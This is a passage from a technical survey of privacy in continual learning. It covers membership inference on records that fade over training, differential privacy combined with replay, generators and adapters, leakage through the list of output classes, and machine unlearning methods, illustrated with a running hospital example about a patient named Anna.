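We can compare Anna, using the same figures as before, with the patient with a broken wrist, who did not return to hospital. We assume that later training removes the same share of each record's effect, about 65% in log-odds, and that the scores of networks trained without the record have a standard deviation of 0.5.

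| | Anna | Broken wrist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct outcome without the record | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Just after training on it | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| In December | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Correct prediction in December? | No | Yes |
| Distance from networks without the record | 3.6 standard deviations | 1.2 standard deviations |

Anna's record is much easier to detect than the other patient's, even though, judged by accuracy, the network has forgotten Anna and remembered the other patient. A network trained without Anna's record would score as high on it as the December network about one time in 6,000, compared with one time in eight for the other patient's record. The two records faded at the same rate, so this apparent contradiction can arise without any difference in forgetting.

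The way Kozal and colleagues selected their photographs makes a faster fall in accuracy likely. If a network completely forgot a photograph with a score above 0.25 but kept all its general skill, its accuracy on that photograph would fall by about 25 percentage points or more. The comparison group was test photographs, which the network had never trained on, so its accuracy on them could not fall for this reason.

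The studies also differ in their data. In the planted-example experiments, the later data came from the same distribution as the earlier data, whereas each new CIFAR-100 task brought ten new classes. When a network trains only on new classes, the old ones are always the wrong answer, so it learns to give them lower probabilities. This reduces accuracy on all photographs from the old classes, including those it never trained on. Comparing networks trained with and without a given photograph would cancel much of that effect.

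The shift isn't needed to explain the clash, though. The ImageNet experiment had no change of classes, and accuracy on the planted photographs had already stopped falling when the attack was still about 70% precise.

A shift may still affect how quickly a trace fades. In the mean-estimation problem, later data hid an example only if they varied in the direction that example had moved the model. New classes might vary in other directions, and an old photograph's trace would then last longer even as accuracy on it collapsed. But new classes might also cause large changes in the network that erase the trace sooner. The unlimited-replay test can't settle this, because it both removed the shift and kept retraining on the memorised photographs.

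### Attacks at successive stages

Settling this question would require running membership inference attacks after each task, which few researchers have done. Ahamed, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) came close in *Privacy Drift*. They grouped CIFAR-100's classes into 20 broader ones and divided the photographs into four parts, each with a different mixture. They trained a network on the parts in sequence, in eight orders, and attacked it after each part using the network's confidence in its predictions.

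The attack's AUC rose and fell with the network's accuracy on its training data, including when several participants trained the network jointly without sharing their data. Ahamed and colleagues define privacy drift as a gradual increase in leakage, but they observed fluctuation in both directions.

The correlation is unsurprising, since an attack based on confidence works best when a model fits its training data closely. The paper reports only one overall AUC at each stage, which doesn't show whether photographs from the first part became harder to detect while new ones became easier. The network was also trained without any method against forgetting.

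Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Incremental Learning in IoT Devices*, applied membership inference attacks to models that keep learning on small internet-connected devices. But nobody appears to have tracked the same examples from task to task under EWC, LwF, stored-logit replay and adapters, and compared the results. Nobody seems to have done this for generative replay or for language models trained with these methods either. For most of the methods, the evidence about single examples is therefore indirect. It comes from the algorithms themselves, accuracy, and studies of distillation and fine-tuning.

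The missing experiment looks feasible, because training on random subsets would avoid much of the difficulty of computing memorisation scores on a data stream. A researcher could train 250 networks through the ten tasks, giving each a random half of every task's photographs, and save every network after each task. Each photograph would be used to train about 125 of the networks and left out of the rest, so the same runs would provide both memorisation scores and LiRA reference models at every stage. Kozal and colleagues needed about ten minutes to train one network on all of CIFAR-100, so testing basic replay this way might take around 40 hours on a single graphics card.

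## Continual learning with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a model reveals about Anna, which none of the usual methods against forgetting do, but it is hard to combine with those methods. If the hospital trains with DP-SGD in January and never uses her record again, the ε it proved in January still holds in December. But replay reuses old records by design, and some other methods reuse them less visibly.

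### What has to be protected

*Lifelong DP* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that an observer sees the model's weights after every task. The paper notes that people can start using a continually trained model before it has learned all its tasks, so the operator has a reason to release each version. The privacy guarantee must therefore hold for the whole series of versions.

The privacy analysis also has to account for whatever the operator carries from one task to the next, such as a buffer, a generator or a set of class averages. Under a property called post-processing, any calculation on the output of a private procedure is as private as that output, provided the calculation doesn't use the original records again. If the hospital produces one of these items privately in January, it can therefore reuse it all year with no further privacy loss for January's patients, whereas each use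 of a raw January record adds to that loss.

Learning without forgetting doesn't use January's records again, so it adds nothing to the privacy loss of January's patients. Elastic weight consolidation uses them again to calculate how important each weight is, so the hospital would have to add noise to those importance values too and count the resulting privacy loss towards January's ε.

The list of classes a model can output also needs protection, because a new entry can reveal that somebody with a particular diagnosis was in the data.

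### How the guarantees add up

Suppose each month's training is differentially private with ε = 1, and Anna's patient record appears only in January's data. February's training starts from the January network and does not use her record. Given that network, her record has no effect on the probability of any February result, and the same is true of later months. Including her record therefore changes the probability of any series of networks by a factor of at most e. Her ε remains 1 however many months follow, even against an observer who has saved every version.

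If Anna is admitted in five different months, five such factors multiply. Basic composition gives ε = 5, and the δs add up in the same way. For an attack with a 1% false-positive rate, that raises the limit on the share of members it can identify from 2.7% to 99.3%. (Since e⁵ × 1% is more than 100%, the second figure comes from applying the definition to the members that the attack misses.)

Tighter accounting helps when there are many small losses. For k tasks with the same ε, and a small extra allowance δ′, advanced composition gives a total of

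ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

With 100 tasks at ε = 0.1 each and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, advanced composition bounds the total ε at about 5.9, compared with 10 from simple addition. For five tasks at ε = 1 each, advanced composition gives a looser bound than simple addition, so the total stays at 5.

*Differential Privacy in Continual Learning* (Tobaben, Alrawajfeh and colleagues, 2024; earlier titled *How to Combine Differential Privacy and Continual Learning*) defines the guarantee task by task. Two streams are neighbours if they differ in one record of one task, so the ε for a person depends on how many tasks that person can appear in. Researchers often build test streams by splitting a collection of photographs, so each photograph appears only once and its total ε doesn't grow across tasks. But patients with chronic illnesses, whom a readmission model is meant to identify, return to hospital repeatedly,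 so their total ε can grow as they appear in more tasks.

### Replaying private imitations

Farquhar and Gal (2019), in *Differentially Private Continual Learning*, considered a hospital that cannot keep patient data permanently. They proposed training a private generator on each batch, then deleting the batch and keeping the generator.

They trained the main network by variational inference, which learns a probability distribution q over the weights instead of a single set of weights. The loss is

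KL(q‖p) − Σₜ E_q[log p(labels of task t | inputs of task t, weights)].

The KL term measures how far q has moved from a starting distribution p, and the sum measures how well the network fits each task. Because each task has its own term, the hospital could estimate January's term from imitation records after deleting the real ones. Farquhar and Gal contrast this with methods that use the distribution learned on one task as the starting distribution for the next. They argue that privacy loss accumulates throughout training in those methods.

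The generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces imitations and another is trained to distinguish them from real examples. Farquhar and Gal clipped the gradients and added noise, much as in DP-SGD. They trained a separate GAN for each class, so each record affected only one GAN.

The experiments used Split MNIST, in which a network learns to recognise handwritten digits in pairs, starting with 0 and 1. In two versions, the GANs had ε = 1 or ε = 2 with δ = 10⁻⁸, and 1% of the images were treated as public data that needed no protection. Replaying images generated by the private GANs worked better than using the public images alone. Without public images, accuracy was significantly worse than with non-private generators, even at ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁴.

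Farquhar and Gal themselves call that last setting too generous. A procedure that published each record with probability 1 in 10,000 would satisfy δ = 10⁻⁴ with ε = 0. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so this procedure would publish at least one image of a given digit about 45% of the time.

The guarantee covers the generators but not the main network, which also trains on the current batch of real records. The January network would therefore have no proven protection for Anna. Her protection in December would depend on how the hospital trained the later networks. If it trained each one from scratch, her record could reach the December network only through the private generator, but if it continued from the old weights, any trace of her record in them would carry over too.

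Chen, Kerkouche and Fritz (2022), in *Private Set Generation with Discriminative Information*, made the replay examples directly, without a generator. They adjusted a small set of artificial images until training on them changed a network's weights in roughly the same direction as training on the real images. The procedure used only clipped and noisy gradients from the real images, so a developer can store and replay the artificial ones freely. As with the generators, a main network that also trains on raw current records needs its own protection.

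### Keeping raw records in the buffer

Other researchers kept real examples and tried to make the released weights private. Desai and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning with Differential Privacy*, adapted averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM), a replay method that uses old examples to correct the direction of each step. It computes a gradient g on new examples and another, r, on examples from the buffer. If a step along g would make the network worse on the old examples, A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

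g̃ = g − (g·r / r·r) r.

For example, if g = (1, −2) and r = (0, 1), the corrected gradient is (1, 0). The developer can make the step private by clipping both gradients and adding noise to them before the correction, which is then post-processing.

Lai and colleagues criticise how this approach calculates the total privacy loss. By their account, Desai and colleagues take the largest loss from any one task, counting the task's new data and its use of the buffer together. That would be right if training used each record in only one task, but it uses records in the buffer in many.

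Suppose Anna's privacy loss is ε = 1 in January and 0.5 in each later month when the hospital replays from a buffer containing her record. If each month's training adds a loss of 1 for new data and, from February, 0.5 for the buffer, the largest monthly loss is 1.5. Anna's own losses over the year add up to 1 + 11 × 0.5 = 6.5. Lai and colleagues consider summing the losses of all the tasks, which here gives 12 × 1 + 11 × 0.5 = 17.5. That total is safe but larger than necessary for someone whose record was new only in January.

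Small buffers make this worse. DP-SGD protects records better when each step uses a small random share of them, because an observer can't tell which steps used a given record. In the analysis by Abadi and colleagues, ε grows roughly in proportion to that share. Drawing 32 records per step from a month's 5,000 uses 0.64% of them, while drawing 32 from a buffer of 500 uses 6.4%. With the same noise and number of steps, ε would be about ten times as large for the buffered records.

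Lai and colleagues wanted a single ε that covers every released version of the model, however many tasks arrive. Their algorithm, L2DP-ML, draws random noise before training starts and adds it to the inputs, a hidden layer and the loss function. Training reuses the same noise throughout, so, by their analysis, the total privacy loss does not grow with the number of steps or tasks. They report significantly better results than earlier methods on altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on data about people's physical activity.

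Their definition, Lifelong DP, also has the odd condition that no shorter series of versions may satisfy a smaller ε than the full series. This condition adds no protection, and it would disqualify an algorithm that leaked less during its early tasks.

The buffer is the weak point of the design. As Lai and colleagues write it, the algorithm draws one noise vector for the inputs, divides it by the batch size and adds the result to every record in the batch. The buffer then stores whole batches of these noisy records. Anyone who obtained the buffer and knew one original record from a batch could work out the noise and subtract it from the other records in that batch.

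Hassanpour, Moradikia and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy Preservation in Robust Continual Learning*, also combined private training with a store of earlier examples. In such designs, the privacy guarantee limits what someone can infer from the model's weights, but it doesn't protect patients if a staff member copies the stored examples or a hacker steals them.

### The leak through the list of classes

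Tobaben and colleagues show that even when private training is sound, the released model can reveal a record if the developer takes the list of possible outputs directly from the training data.

Suppose a hospital trains a network to predict which form of a rare disease a patient has. In January, every patient with the disease has Type 1, so the network can answer only "no disease" or "Type 1". In February, one patient has Type 2, and the hospital adds that label to the network. Anyone who compares the two versions, or sees "Type 2" among the February network's possible answers, learns that somebody in February's data had it. An observer who knows that only one patient could have had Type 2 also learns who it was.

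Noise in the weights doesn't help. Let S be the set of all networks that can answer "Type 2". With this patient's record the outcome is certain to be in S, and without it the outcome can't be, so the definition of differential privacy requires

1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ.

No ε satisfies this unless δ is 1, which means no protection. The problem is especially relevant to continual learning because new tasks often introduce new classes.

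One remedy is to fix the list before looking at the data. The hospital could give its network an output for every diagnosis in a public catalogue, including thousands that none of its patients have. When Tobaben and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with differential privacy, they found that a list much longer than necessary could have very little effect on accuracy. If a patient's diagnosis was missing from the catalogue, the hospital would have to leave that patient out or use the label "other".

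The alternative is to choose the labels from the data with a separate private procedure. A standard method counts the records with each label, adds random noise to the counts and keeps only labels whose noisy count exceeds a threshold. With Laplace noise, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the threshold is about 11.8. A label with one patient is kept about once in 100,000 runs, and one with five patients about once in 1,800. A label with 20 patients is almost always kept. Tobaben and colleagues also warn that learning the labels privately risks losing small classes.

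### Private class averages and adapters

Tobaben and colleagues avoid buffers by starting from a network pretrained on other data. They use it in two ways.

The cosine classifier is a private version of a method that stores each class's average features from a frozen network. The developer scales each record's feature vector to length 1, adds up the vectors by class and adds Gaussian noise to each sum. A new record gets the label of the class whose noisy sum is closest in direction to the record's own features. Because only direction matters, the developer doesn't need to divide each sum by the number of records in the class, which is also private.

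Because one record changes one sum by a vector of length 1, the usual formula at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ gives noise with a standard deviation of about 4.8 for each feature. With 768 features, the noise vector has a length of about 134. If a typical record has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the true average of its class, its similarity to the noisy sum would be about 0.44 for a class of 500 records, 0.17 for a class of 100 and 0.02 for a class of ten.

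This also suggests why a long list of unused labels does little harm. Each empty class must also have a sum, made only of noise, because omitting it would reveal that nobody had that label. A random vector with 768 features is nearly at right angles to almost any other vector, so even the best match among 10,000 empty classes would typically have a similarity of only about 0.14. Large classes have similarities well above that, but a class of ten would usually fall below it.

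When a new task arrives, the developer adds new noisy sums and leaves the old ones unchanged. If the hospital sees more patients in February with a diagnosis it recorded in January, it can add February's noisy sum to January's. An observer who subtracts one release from another recovers only February's noisy sum, which is already private. The old averages don't degrade, but a frozen network can't learn new features, so this approach should suit records that resemble the pretraining data.

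For data that differ more, Tobaben and colleagues train a separate adapter for each task with DP-SGD and combine the adapters' outputs when the model makes a prediction. As with ordinary frozen adapters, any trace of Anna in the January adapter would last as long as the hospital used that adapter, but ε would limit the trace's strength. However, storage and computation grow with the number of tasks. Because the adapters are trained separately, their confidence scores also may not be comparable.

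Neither approach protects the pretraining data. If Anna's record had been in that data, adding noise during the hospital's later training would not hide it.

### Giving sensitive words more noise

DP-SGD gives every record the same limit, even if most of a document is harmless. *Forget What's Sensitive, Remember What Matters* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeCL, a method for language models that adds more noise to sensitive tokens and is designed to make the model forget them later.

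PeCL scores each token's sensitivity between 0 and 1. The score combines how surprising the model finds the token with how closely the token is associated with particular tasks. Each token then receives its own budget:

ε = 1 + 9(1 − score)².

If the score depended only on surprise, it would equal 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave the token. A token with p = 0.01 would have an ε of about 1, and one with p = 0.9 would have an ε of about 8.3. But predictable words can be sensitive, such as the name of a disease in a letter from a specialist clinic. The rule could also protect Anna's phone number less as the model memorised it, because the digits would become more predictable and so receive less noise.

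PeCL adds the noise to the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token as it enters the model. Zhan and colleagues claim a guarantee for that embedding, which is much narrower than a guarantee for the trained model. They acknowledge that the noise doesn't by itself stop the weights from memorising sensitive information. The loss function still compares the model's predictions with the true tokens, so those tokens also influence the weights without any noise added. The score that sets the noise also depends on the private text, and the guarantee doesn't account for that.

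The guarantee also covers only one token at a time. A name may span several tokens and appear in many documents, and every training pass that uses a fresh noisy copy reveals more about the name. If a five-token name had ε = 1 for each token, basic composition would give the whole name ε = 5 after a single use.

Even for one token, the formula adds too little noise. PeCL clips embeddings to a maximum length C and sets the noise as if replacing a token could move the embedding by at most C, but two embeddings of length C that point in opposite directions are 2C apart. For such a pair, with a stated ε of 10 and δ of 10⁻⁵, an exact calculation at the same ε gives a δ of about 0.28.

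PeCL uses two parts of its loss function to encourage forgetting. The first is a penalty on changing the adapter's weights. This penalty is weaker for tasks whose text is more sensitive on average, so a single sensitive record in an ordinary batch benefits little. The second multiplies the model's error on each highly sensitive token by a positive number. Minimising this term would teach the model to predict those tokens better, so it could cause forgetting only if it had a negative weight in the total loss. Neither part comes with a privacy guarantee.

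Zhan and colleagues report that their training method is more accurate on earlier tasks than competing methods. This is evidence that it preserves useful knowledge, but a privacy claim would need a stronger proof or tests such as membership inference on the final weights.

### Hiding whether someone took part

When an operator trains after a fixed number of records, removing one person changes every later batch. Suppose a service updates its model after every three records, and the stream is ABC, DEF, GHI. Without B, the batches would have been ACD, EFG and so on. The usual proofs for a series of releases don't allow for this, because they assume that only one position in the stream changes. The hospital avoids the problem because it closes each batch at the end of the month, so removing Anna affects only January's batch.

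*Continual Learning With Participation Privacy* (Chan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem by making the batch sizes random. Records wait in a queue, and the system releases them in batches of between U and 2U records. If B is missing, the batch that would have contained it can be one record smaller, and all later batches can stay the same. With suitable random sizes, an observer can't easily tell whether B was present. Chan and colleagues prove that adding or removing one record then changes at most two neighbouring batches.

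Each group produces one clipped average gradient. A standard mechanism for releasing running totals privately adds noise to the sum of these updates, and the operator publishes the resulting model. Because one person may affect two groups, the mechanism has to protect a change to a single group with half of the ε allotted to the updates. For example, if the operator splits a total of ε = 2 equally between the grouping and the updates, the mechanism must satisfy ε = 0.5 for a change to one group.

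The guarantee covers every released model and the timing of the releases, so it protects against a snapshot observer. It still holds if people react to one version in ways that change the data for the next. Many proofs assume a fixed stream, but Chan and colleagues give conditions under which such a proof also covers this feedback. The mechanism must use fresh randomness in every round, and later records must not change how much the releases reveal about an earlier one. An earlier version of the paper stated a slightly weaker condition. Common running-total mechanisms meet the current one, but optimisers that carry extra information, such as momentum, between steps need a separate check.

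Stronger privacy means longer delays. The minimum group size U is proportional to log(1/δ)/ε, where ε and δ are the part of the privacy budget used for grouping, so halving this ε doubles U. The limit on the number of waiting records also grows slowly with the length of the stream. Since the delay is measured in arrivals, a small clinic could wait much longer than a large online service for the same guarantee.

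The guarantee covers one event in the stream, and a person may contribute several. For k events, it becomes kε, and δ grows by a factor of

1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε).

Five events with ε = 1 each give ε = 5 and a δ about 86 times as large. In the example of five monthly training runs, δ was only five times as large because each run had its own guarantee and contained only one of Anna's records.

Chan and colleagues use each record once and don't include a method against forgetting. Adding a raw replay buffer would use records again, so their privacy proof would no longer apply without further accounting. A private generator could supply old examples, but training it would use up some of each person's privacy budget.

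### Whether the noise makes forgetting worse

*Differentially Private Continual Learning Using Pre-Trained Models*, a 2024 workshop version of Tobaben and colleagues' work, describes a conflict between continual learning, which has to retain knowledge across tasks, and differential privacy, which restricts how much a model can memorise about individual samples. The conflict is mild for patterns that many people share and severe for rare ones. For example, a model trained with differential privacy can learn what typical influenza looks like from thousands of patients' records, but it can't learn much from one patient's record alone.

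Noise can also cause forgetting directly. Suppose a weight matters for January's patients but has no effect on the predictions for later ones. Ordinary training on later batches would leave it where it was. DP-SGD adds noise to every trainable weight at every step, and nothing in the new data pulls this one back. If each step moves it by random noise with standard deviation s, and January's loss has curvature h in that direction, then after T steps the expected loss on January's patients has risen by

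½hs²T.

The same thing happens in every such direction. Freezing the network prevents this drift, which is one advantage of class averages and separate adapters.

The noise also weakens methods that correct for forgetting. In private A-GEM, the buffer gradient r has a length of at most C before the developer adds noise. With 32 replayed examples and noise of standard deviation C on the sum of their gradients, the average gradient has noise of standard deviation C/32 in each weight. In a network with a million trainable weights, that noise has a total length of about 31C. The noisy gradient therefore points in an almost random direction, and removing the conflict along it eliminates on average only about 0.1% of the real conflict. Larger batches or fewer trainable weights would make the correction more useful.

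Clipping could have the opposite effect, since it limits how far a new task can move the weights. A private model may also appear to forget less because it learned less in the first place. In a hypothetical example, a non-private network's accuracy on January's patients falls from 90% to 70% over the year, while a private network's falls from 60% to 50%. The private network has forgotten half as much, but in December the non-private network is still 20 percentage points more accurate on those patients.

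To measure how the noise affects forgetting, experimenters would need to report accuracy on each task immediately after training on it and again after the final task, with and without noise. They should also report accuracy on small classes separately, since overall accuracy can hide losses there.

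## Deleting data from models that keep learning

Suppose Anna asks the hospital in December to delete her data. The hospital already erased her record at the end of January, but the network's weights still depend on it. Unlearning means changing the network so that its weights no longer depend on her record. The result is usually compared with a network trained in the same way without her record. Unlearning is exact if its results follow the same probability distribution as the results of such retraining.

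The hospital can't retrain, because it no longer has the old records. A common shortcut is to split the training data into parts and train a separate model on each, so that a deletion affects only one model. Özdenizci, Rueckert and Legenstein (2025), in *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning*, point out that this also fails in continual learning, because retraining even one of the models requires old data.

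The hospital also can't simply reverse the training step it took on Anna's record, because February's training started from weights that her record had already changed, and March's started from February's result. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) examines methods that use only gradients computed on the data to be deleted. The results of these methods depend on the order of the earlier training stages, so a method that ignores this order can't always match retraining. Methods that reduce forgetting make deletion even harder because they are designed to preserve what the network learned in January.

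A deletion may also fail to last. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) warns that later training may reactivate what a deletion was meant to remove. *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (2026) describes a similar problem when deletion requests keep arriving, where previously deleted examples return as the model processes new requests.

### Why poor accuracy is not deletion

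An operator might try to delete a task by training the model to do badly on it. Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, explain why this can reveal the deletion. Other tasks may have taught the model something useful for the deleted task, in which case a model that had never trained on the deleted task would do better than chance. If the model instead guesses at random, an observer can infer that it once learned the task and that somebody asked for its removal.

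The same applies to a single record. Networks trained without Anna's record give her return a probability of about 0.10. If the hospital tried to delete her record by forcing its network's prediction to 0.50, the most uncertain value, that prediction would be 4.4 standard deviations from those of the other networks in log-odds. The December network's prediction was only 3.6 standard deviations away before the hospital intervened, so the change would make her record easier to detect.

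Liu and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on five tasks and then deleting two. They compared the networks' outputs on the deleted tasks with those of networks that had never learned them. The networks that had never learned the tasks also differed a little from one another, which gave a normal range of variation. For DER++, the replay method that stores old outputs, they deleted a task by removing its stored examples and training the network to give every class equal probability.

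On handwritten digits with scrambled pixels, networks that had never learned the tasks were an average distance of 0.07 from each other. These DER++ networks were an average of 0.66 from them, and none of the comparisons fell within the normal range. On CIFAR-10, 60% of them did, so this kind of deletion doesn't always stand out.

Membership inference tests deletion more directly than accuracy does, but its results also need to be compared with those from a retrained model. *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* (2025) reports an attack accuracy of 50.00% on data deleted by its method and treats this as evidence of privacy. But an attack that gives the same answer for every record also scores 50% when half the records are training data and half are not. In the same experiments, the attack scored about 45% on another model, so an attacker who reversed its answers would be right about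 55% of the time.

### Keeping temporary tasks in separate networks

Liu and colleagues' method, CLPU-DER++, avoids training the main network on data that may need to be deleted. The user labels each new task as permanent or temporary. The main network learns permanent tasks with DER++. For a temporary task, the system copies the main network and trains only the copy.

If the user later asks for deletion, the system discards the copy and the task's stored examples. The main network never trained on those examples, so it needs no change. If the user decides to keep the task, the system trains the main network to reproduce the copy's outputs on the stored examples, then discards the copy.

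This makes deletion exact, as long as the main network never replays examples from temporary tasks. The published pseudocode seems to allow such replay, because it includes every task that the user hasn't deleted. The accompanying text describes replaying only permanent tasks when a copy is merged, but exact deletion requires this restriction whenever the main network replays examples.

In the experiments, 92% to 100% of comparisons with networks that had never learned the deleted tasks fell within the normal range. Accuracy on the remaining CIFAR-100 tasks was 63.9%, compared with 66.7% for ordinary DER++.

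This method requires one complete extra network for each temporary task. Any patient might request deletion, so the hospital would have to treat every month as a temporary task and store twelve extra networks by December. It would also lose much of the benefit of continual learning, because the main network couldn't learn from a month's data until the hospital made that month permanent, and after that the method could no longer delete the data.

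### Sharing one network between tasks

Özdenizci and colleagues reduce the storage needed with privacy-aware lifelong learning (PALL), which gives each task its own part of a single network. During training, the system scores every weight's importance to the new task and selects the highest-scoring share in each layer, such as 10%. The selection can include weights trained for earlier tasks, but the system keeps those fixed and trains only the other selected weights.

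After training on a task, PALL freezes the selected weights and stores a mask, a list of ones and zeros that records which weights the task uses. It resets the weights that no task uses to random values, so that they keep no information about this one. It also stores some raw examples with the network's outputs on them.

To delete a task, PALL resets the weights trained on that task and discards the task's mask and stored examples. This can harm performance on later tasks that reuse those weights, so PALL retrains the reused weights for about 50 steps on the later tasks' stored examples. In the experiments, only 1% to 4% of the weights needed this retraining.

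The table compares PALL with training a separate network for each task. Accuracy is the average on the remaining tasks after three deletions. The sizes are for networks holding all the tasks and exclude the stored examples.

| Photographs | Tasks | PALL accuracy | Separate networks' accuracy | PALL size | Separate networks' size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 94.3% | 95.2% | 49 MB | 213 MB |
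| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 72.4% | 73.2% | 107 MB | 813 MB |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 62.1% | 61.7% | 34 MB | 413 MB |

PALL saves space because a mask needs one bit per weight, while another copy of the network needs 32.

Özdenizci and colleagues claim exact unlearning of any task, meaning that the resulting network matches the distribution of networks trained without that task. The claim is convincing for the most recent task but doubtful for an earlier task whose weights a later task reused. Suppose February's part of the network used some of January's weights. The hospital trained February's own weights to work with January's, and chose February's mask while January's weights were in place. Resetting January's weights leaves February's weights and mask unchanged, so January's data can still influence both. The repair step also trains the network to match February's stored outputs, which it produced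 using January's weights.

PALL would also be awkward for the hospital because it deletes whole tasks, so removing Anna's data would mean removing everything the network learned from January's patients. It must also be told which task each query belongs to, but every month's patients require the same prediction, and a new patient doesn't belong to any earlier month. Özdenizci and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The stored examples are another risk because they are raw records.

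### Certified unlearning

A less demanding standard, certified unlearning, allows a small difference between the results of deletion and those of retraining. It limits this difference with the same inequality as differential privacy, applied in both directions. A network trained with DP-SGD already meets this standard for any one record, at its proven ε and δ, without any change. But if 50 patients ask for deletion and δ is zero, ε becomes 50 times as large.

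Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, developed a theory of certified unlearning for models trained without such protection. Their model learns each task by minimising

loss on the new data + (λ/2)·‖w − w_old‖².

The penalty resembles that of elastic weight consolidation, but treats all weights as equally important.

They measure how much worse the published model does on the remaining tasks than the best possible single set of weights, and split this excess loss into two parts:

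E_total = E_learning + E_unlearning.

The first part is the excess loss of a model retrained perfectly on the remaining tasks, one after another. The second is the further loss from publishing an approximation to that model. If the best possible average loss is 0.30, the retrained model's is 0.38 and the published model's is 0.43, then the learning part is 0.08 and the unlearning part is 0.05. A penalty strong enough to reduce the first part can increase the second, because it also preserves data that somebody may later want deleted.

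The simplest method leaves the weights alone and relies on natural forgetting, with added noise to hide what remains. If no record's gradient is longer than L, one month's training can move the weights by at most L/λ, because the pull of the penalty has to balance the gradient. Each later month multiplies the remaining effect by at most ρ = λ/(λ + μ), where μ is the smallest curvature of the loss. After k further months, the gap between the current model and one retrained without January is therefore at most

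γ = (L/λ)·ρᵏ.

With L = μ = 1 and k = 11, γ is about 0.0005 for λ = 1 and 0.035 for λ = 9, so the bound on what must be hidden is about 70 times as large under the stronger penalty. For December's data, the stronger penalty gives the smaller bound (0.11 versus 1) because it let the model learn less from that month. On a non-convex loss, μ can be negative and ρ can exceed 1, in which case the bound grows with time.

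The noise needed in each weight has a standard deviation of γ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, or about 4.8γ at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Hu and colleagues therefore also developed a method that corrects the weights before adding noise, so that there is a smaller gap to hide. For each task, it stores the change in the weights and an estimate of the loss's curvature (the Hessian), then uses the curvature to calculate how much of that change remains after later training. If training on January's data raised a weight by 0.8 and each later month's training halved the effect, 0.2 would remain after March, and the method would subtract it. The calculation is exact for a quadratic loss but only approximate for a neural network.

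A hybrid version uses the correction only for tasks learned since the previous deletion request. For older tasks, it relies on natural forgetting and discards the information stored about them. Hu and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-100, divided into 30 tasks, training only the last three layers of a pretrained network. The curvature results below use a simplified estimate that treats each weight separately.

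| Method | Time | Peak memory | Final distance from retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 951 s | 932 MB | 0 |
| Natural forgetting | 261 s | 974 MB | 0.0835 |
| Curvature correction | 284 s | 1,130 MB | 0.0094 |
| Hybrid | 278 s | 1,114 MB | 0.0451 |

A more detailed curvature estimate reduced the distance only to 0.0087 and used 5,679 MB. The order of requests also mattered, and with the detailed estimate the final error was about twice as large when some requests concerned tasks learned before an earlier deletion. With added noise, the curvature methods stayed close to the accuracy of retraining, while natural forgetting was much more sensitive to how loose the bound was.

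The certificate covers each published model separately, so it doesn't limit what a snapshot observer can learn by comparing versions. The operator's internal copy may also retain deleted information, although Hu and colleagues offer stronger variants that cover that copy too. The full curvature method keeps the movements of deleted tasks because it needs them to correct later deletions. Each movement is the difference between two successive models, the same information a snapshot observer would use to attack January's records.

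The theory also requires bounds on the loss's gradient and curvature, which Hu and colleagues had to estimate for their experiments. It covers only this simple penalty, and they leave replay and elastic weight consolidation to future work.

### Streams of deletion requests

*Machine Unlearning for Streaming Forgetting* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that has finished training but receives a stream of deletion requests. Its algorithm, SAFE, calculates the gradient over the whole training set once, then subtracts the contribution of deleted records as requests arrive. It also estimates what a retrained model would predict for those records. For each request, SAFE takes one step from the original weights and adds noise. Since it always starts from those weights, approximation errors don't build up from one model to the next.

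Shen and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total extra loss compared with retraining after every request. Their bound for T requests is

regret ≤ O(√T + V_T),

where V_T is the total distance that the perfectly retrained weights move. If V_T grows more slowly than T, the average extra loss per request shrinks towards zero. If each deletion moves the ideal weights by a similar amount, V_T grows in proportion to T and the bound allows the average to stay constant.

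The bound doesn't require a convex loss, but it's hard to reconcile with the noise that the same theorem requires for privacy. That noise doesn't shrink as requests accumulate, so with a curved loss function it would normally raise the loss by a similar amount each time, for a total increase proportional to T.

In tests with 20 requests of 400 images each, SAFE took 2.55 seconds per request on CIFAR-10, about a fifth as long as the next-fastest method. Its test accuracy was 88.3%, compared with 91.2% for retraining. A membership attack scored 72.6% on SAFE's models, well above the 64.4% it scored on retrained ones. SAFE doesn't need the rest of the training data again, but it reuses all previously deleted records at each new request. The operator therefore has to keep those records, which is awkward for a deletion method.

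*Online Learning and Unlearning* (2025) covers models that receive both new data and deletion requests. For strongly convex losses, its regret bound after T learning steps and k deletions is O(log T + k²d), where d is the number of weights. Ten deletions add 100 times as much to the bound as one, and for a network with millions of weights, even one deletion adds a very large term. *Mo' Memory, Mo' Problems* (Stewart, 2025) gives a logarithmic regret bound for a method with a fixed memory requirement. These bounds can't be used to rank the methods, because they rest on different assumptions and SAFE never has to learn new data.

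### Risk to the records that remain

If the hospital removed only Anna's record and then released the new network, a snapshot observer might see her predicted probability fall from 0.40 to 0.10 while other patients' probabilities barely changed. The observer might then conclude that her record had been in the data and that she had asked for it to be deleted. Processing many deletion requests together would make this inference harder.

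Deletion can also expose other people's records, as Borkar and colleagues found with email addresses. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) found that removing the training examples most vulnerable to attack made other examples vulnerable. Removing random examples did not have this effect. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, looked for a similar effect across all the remaining data.

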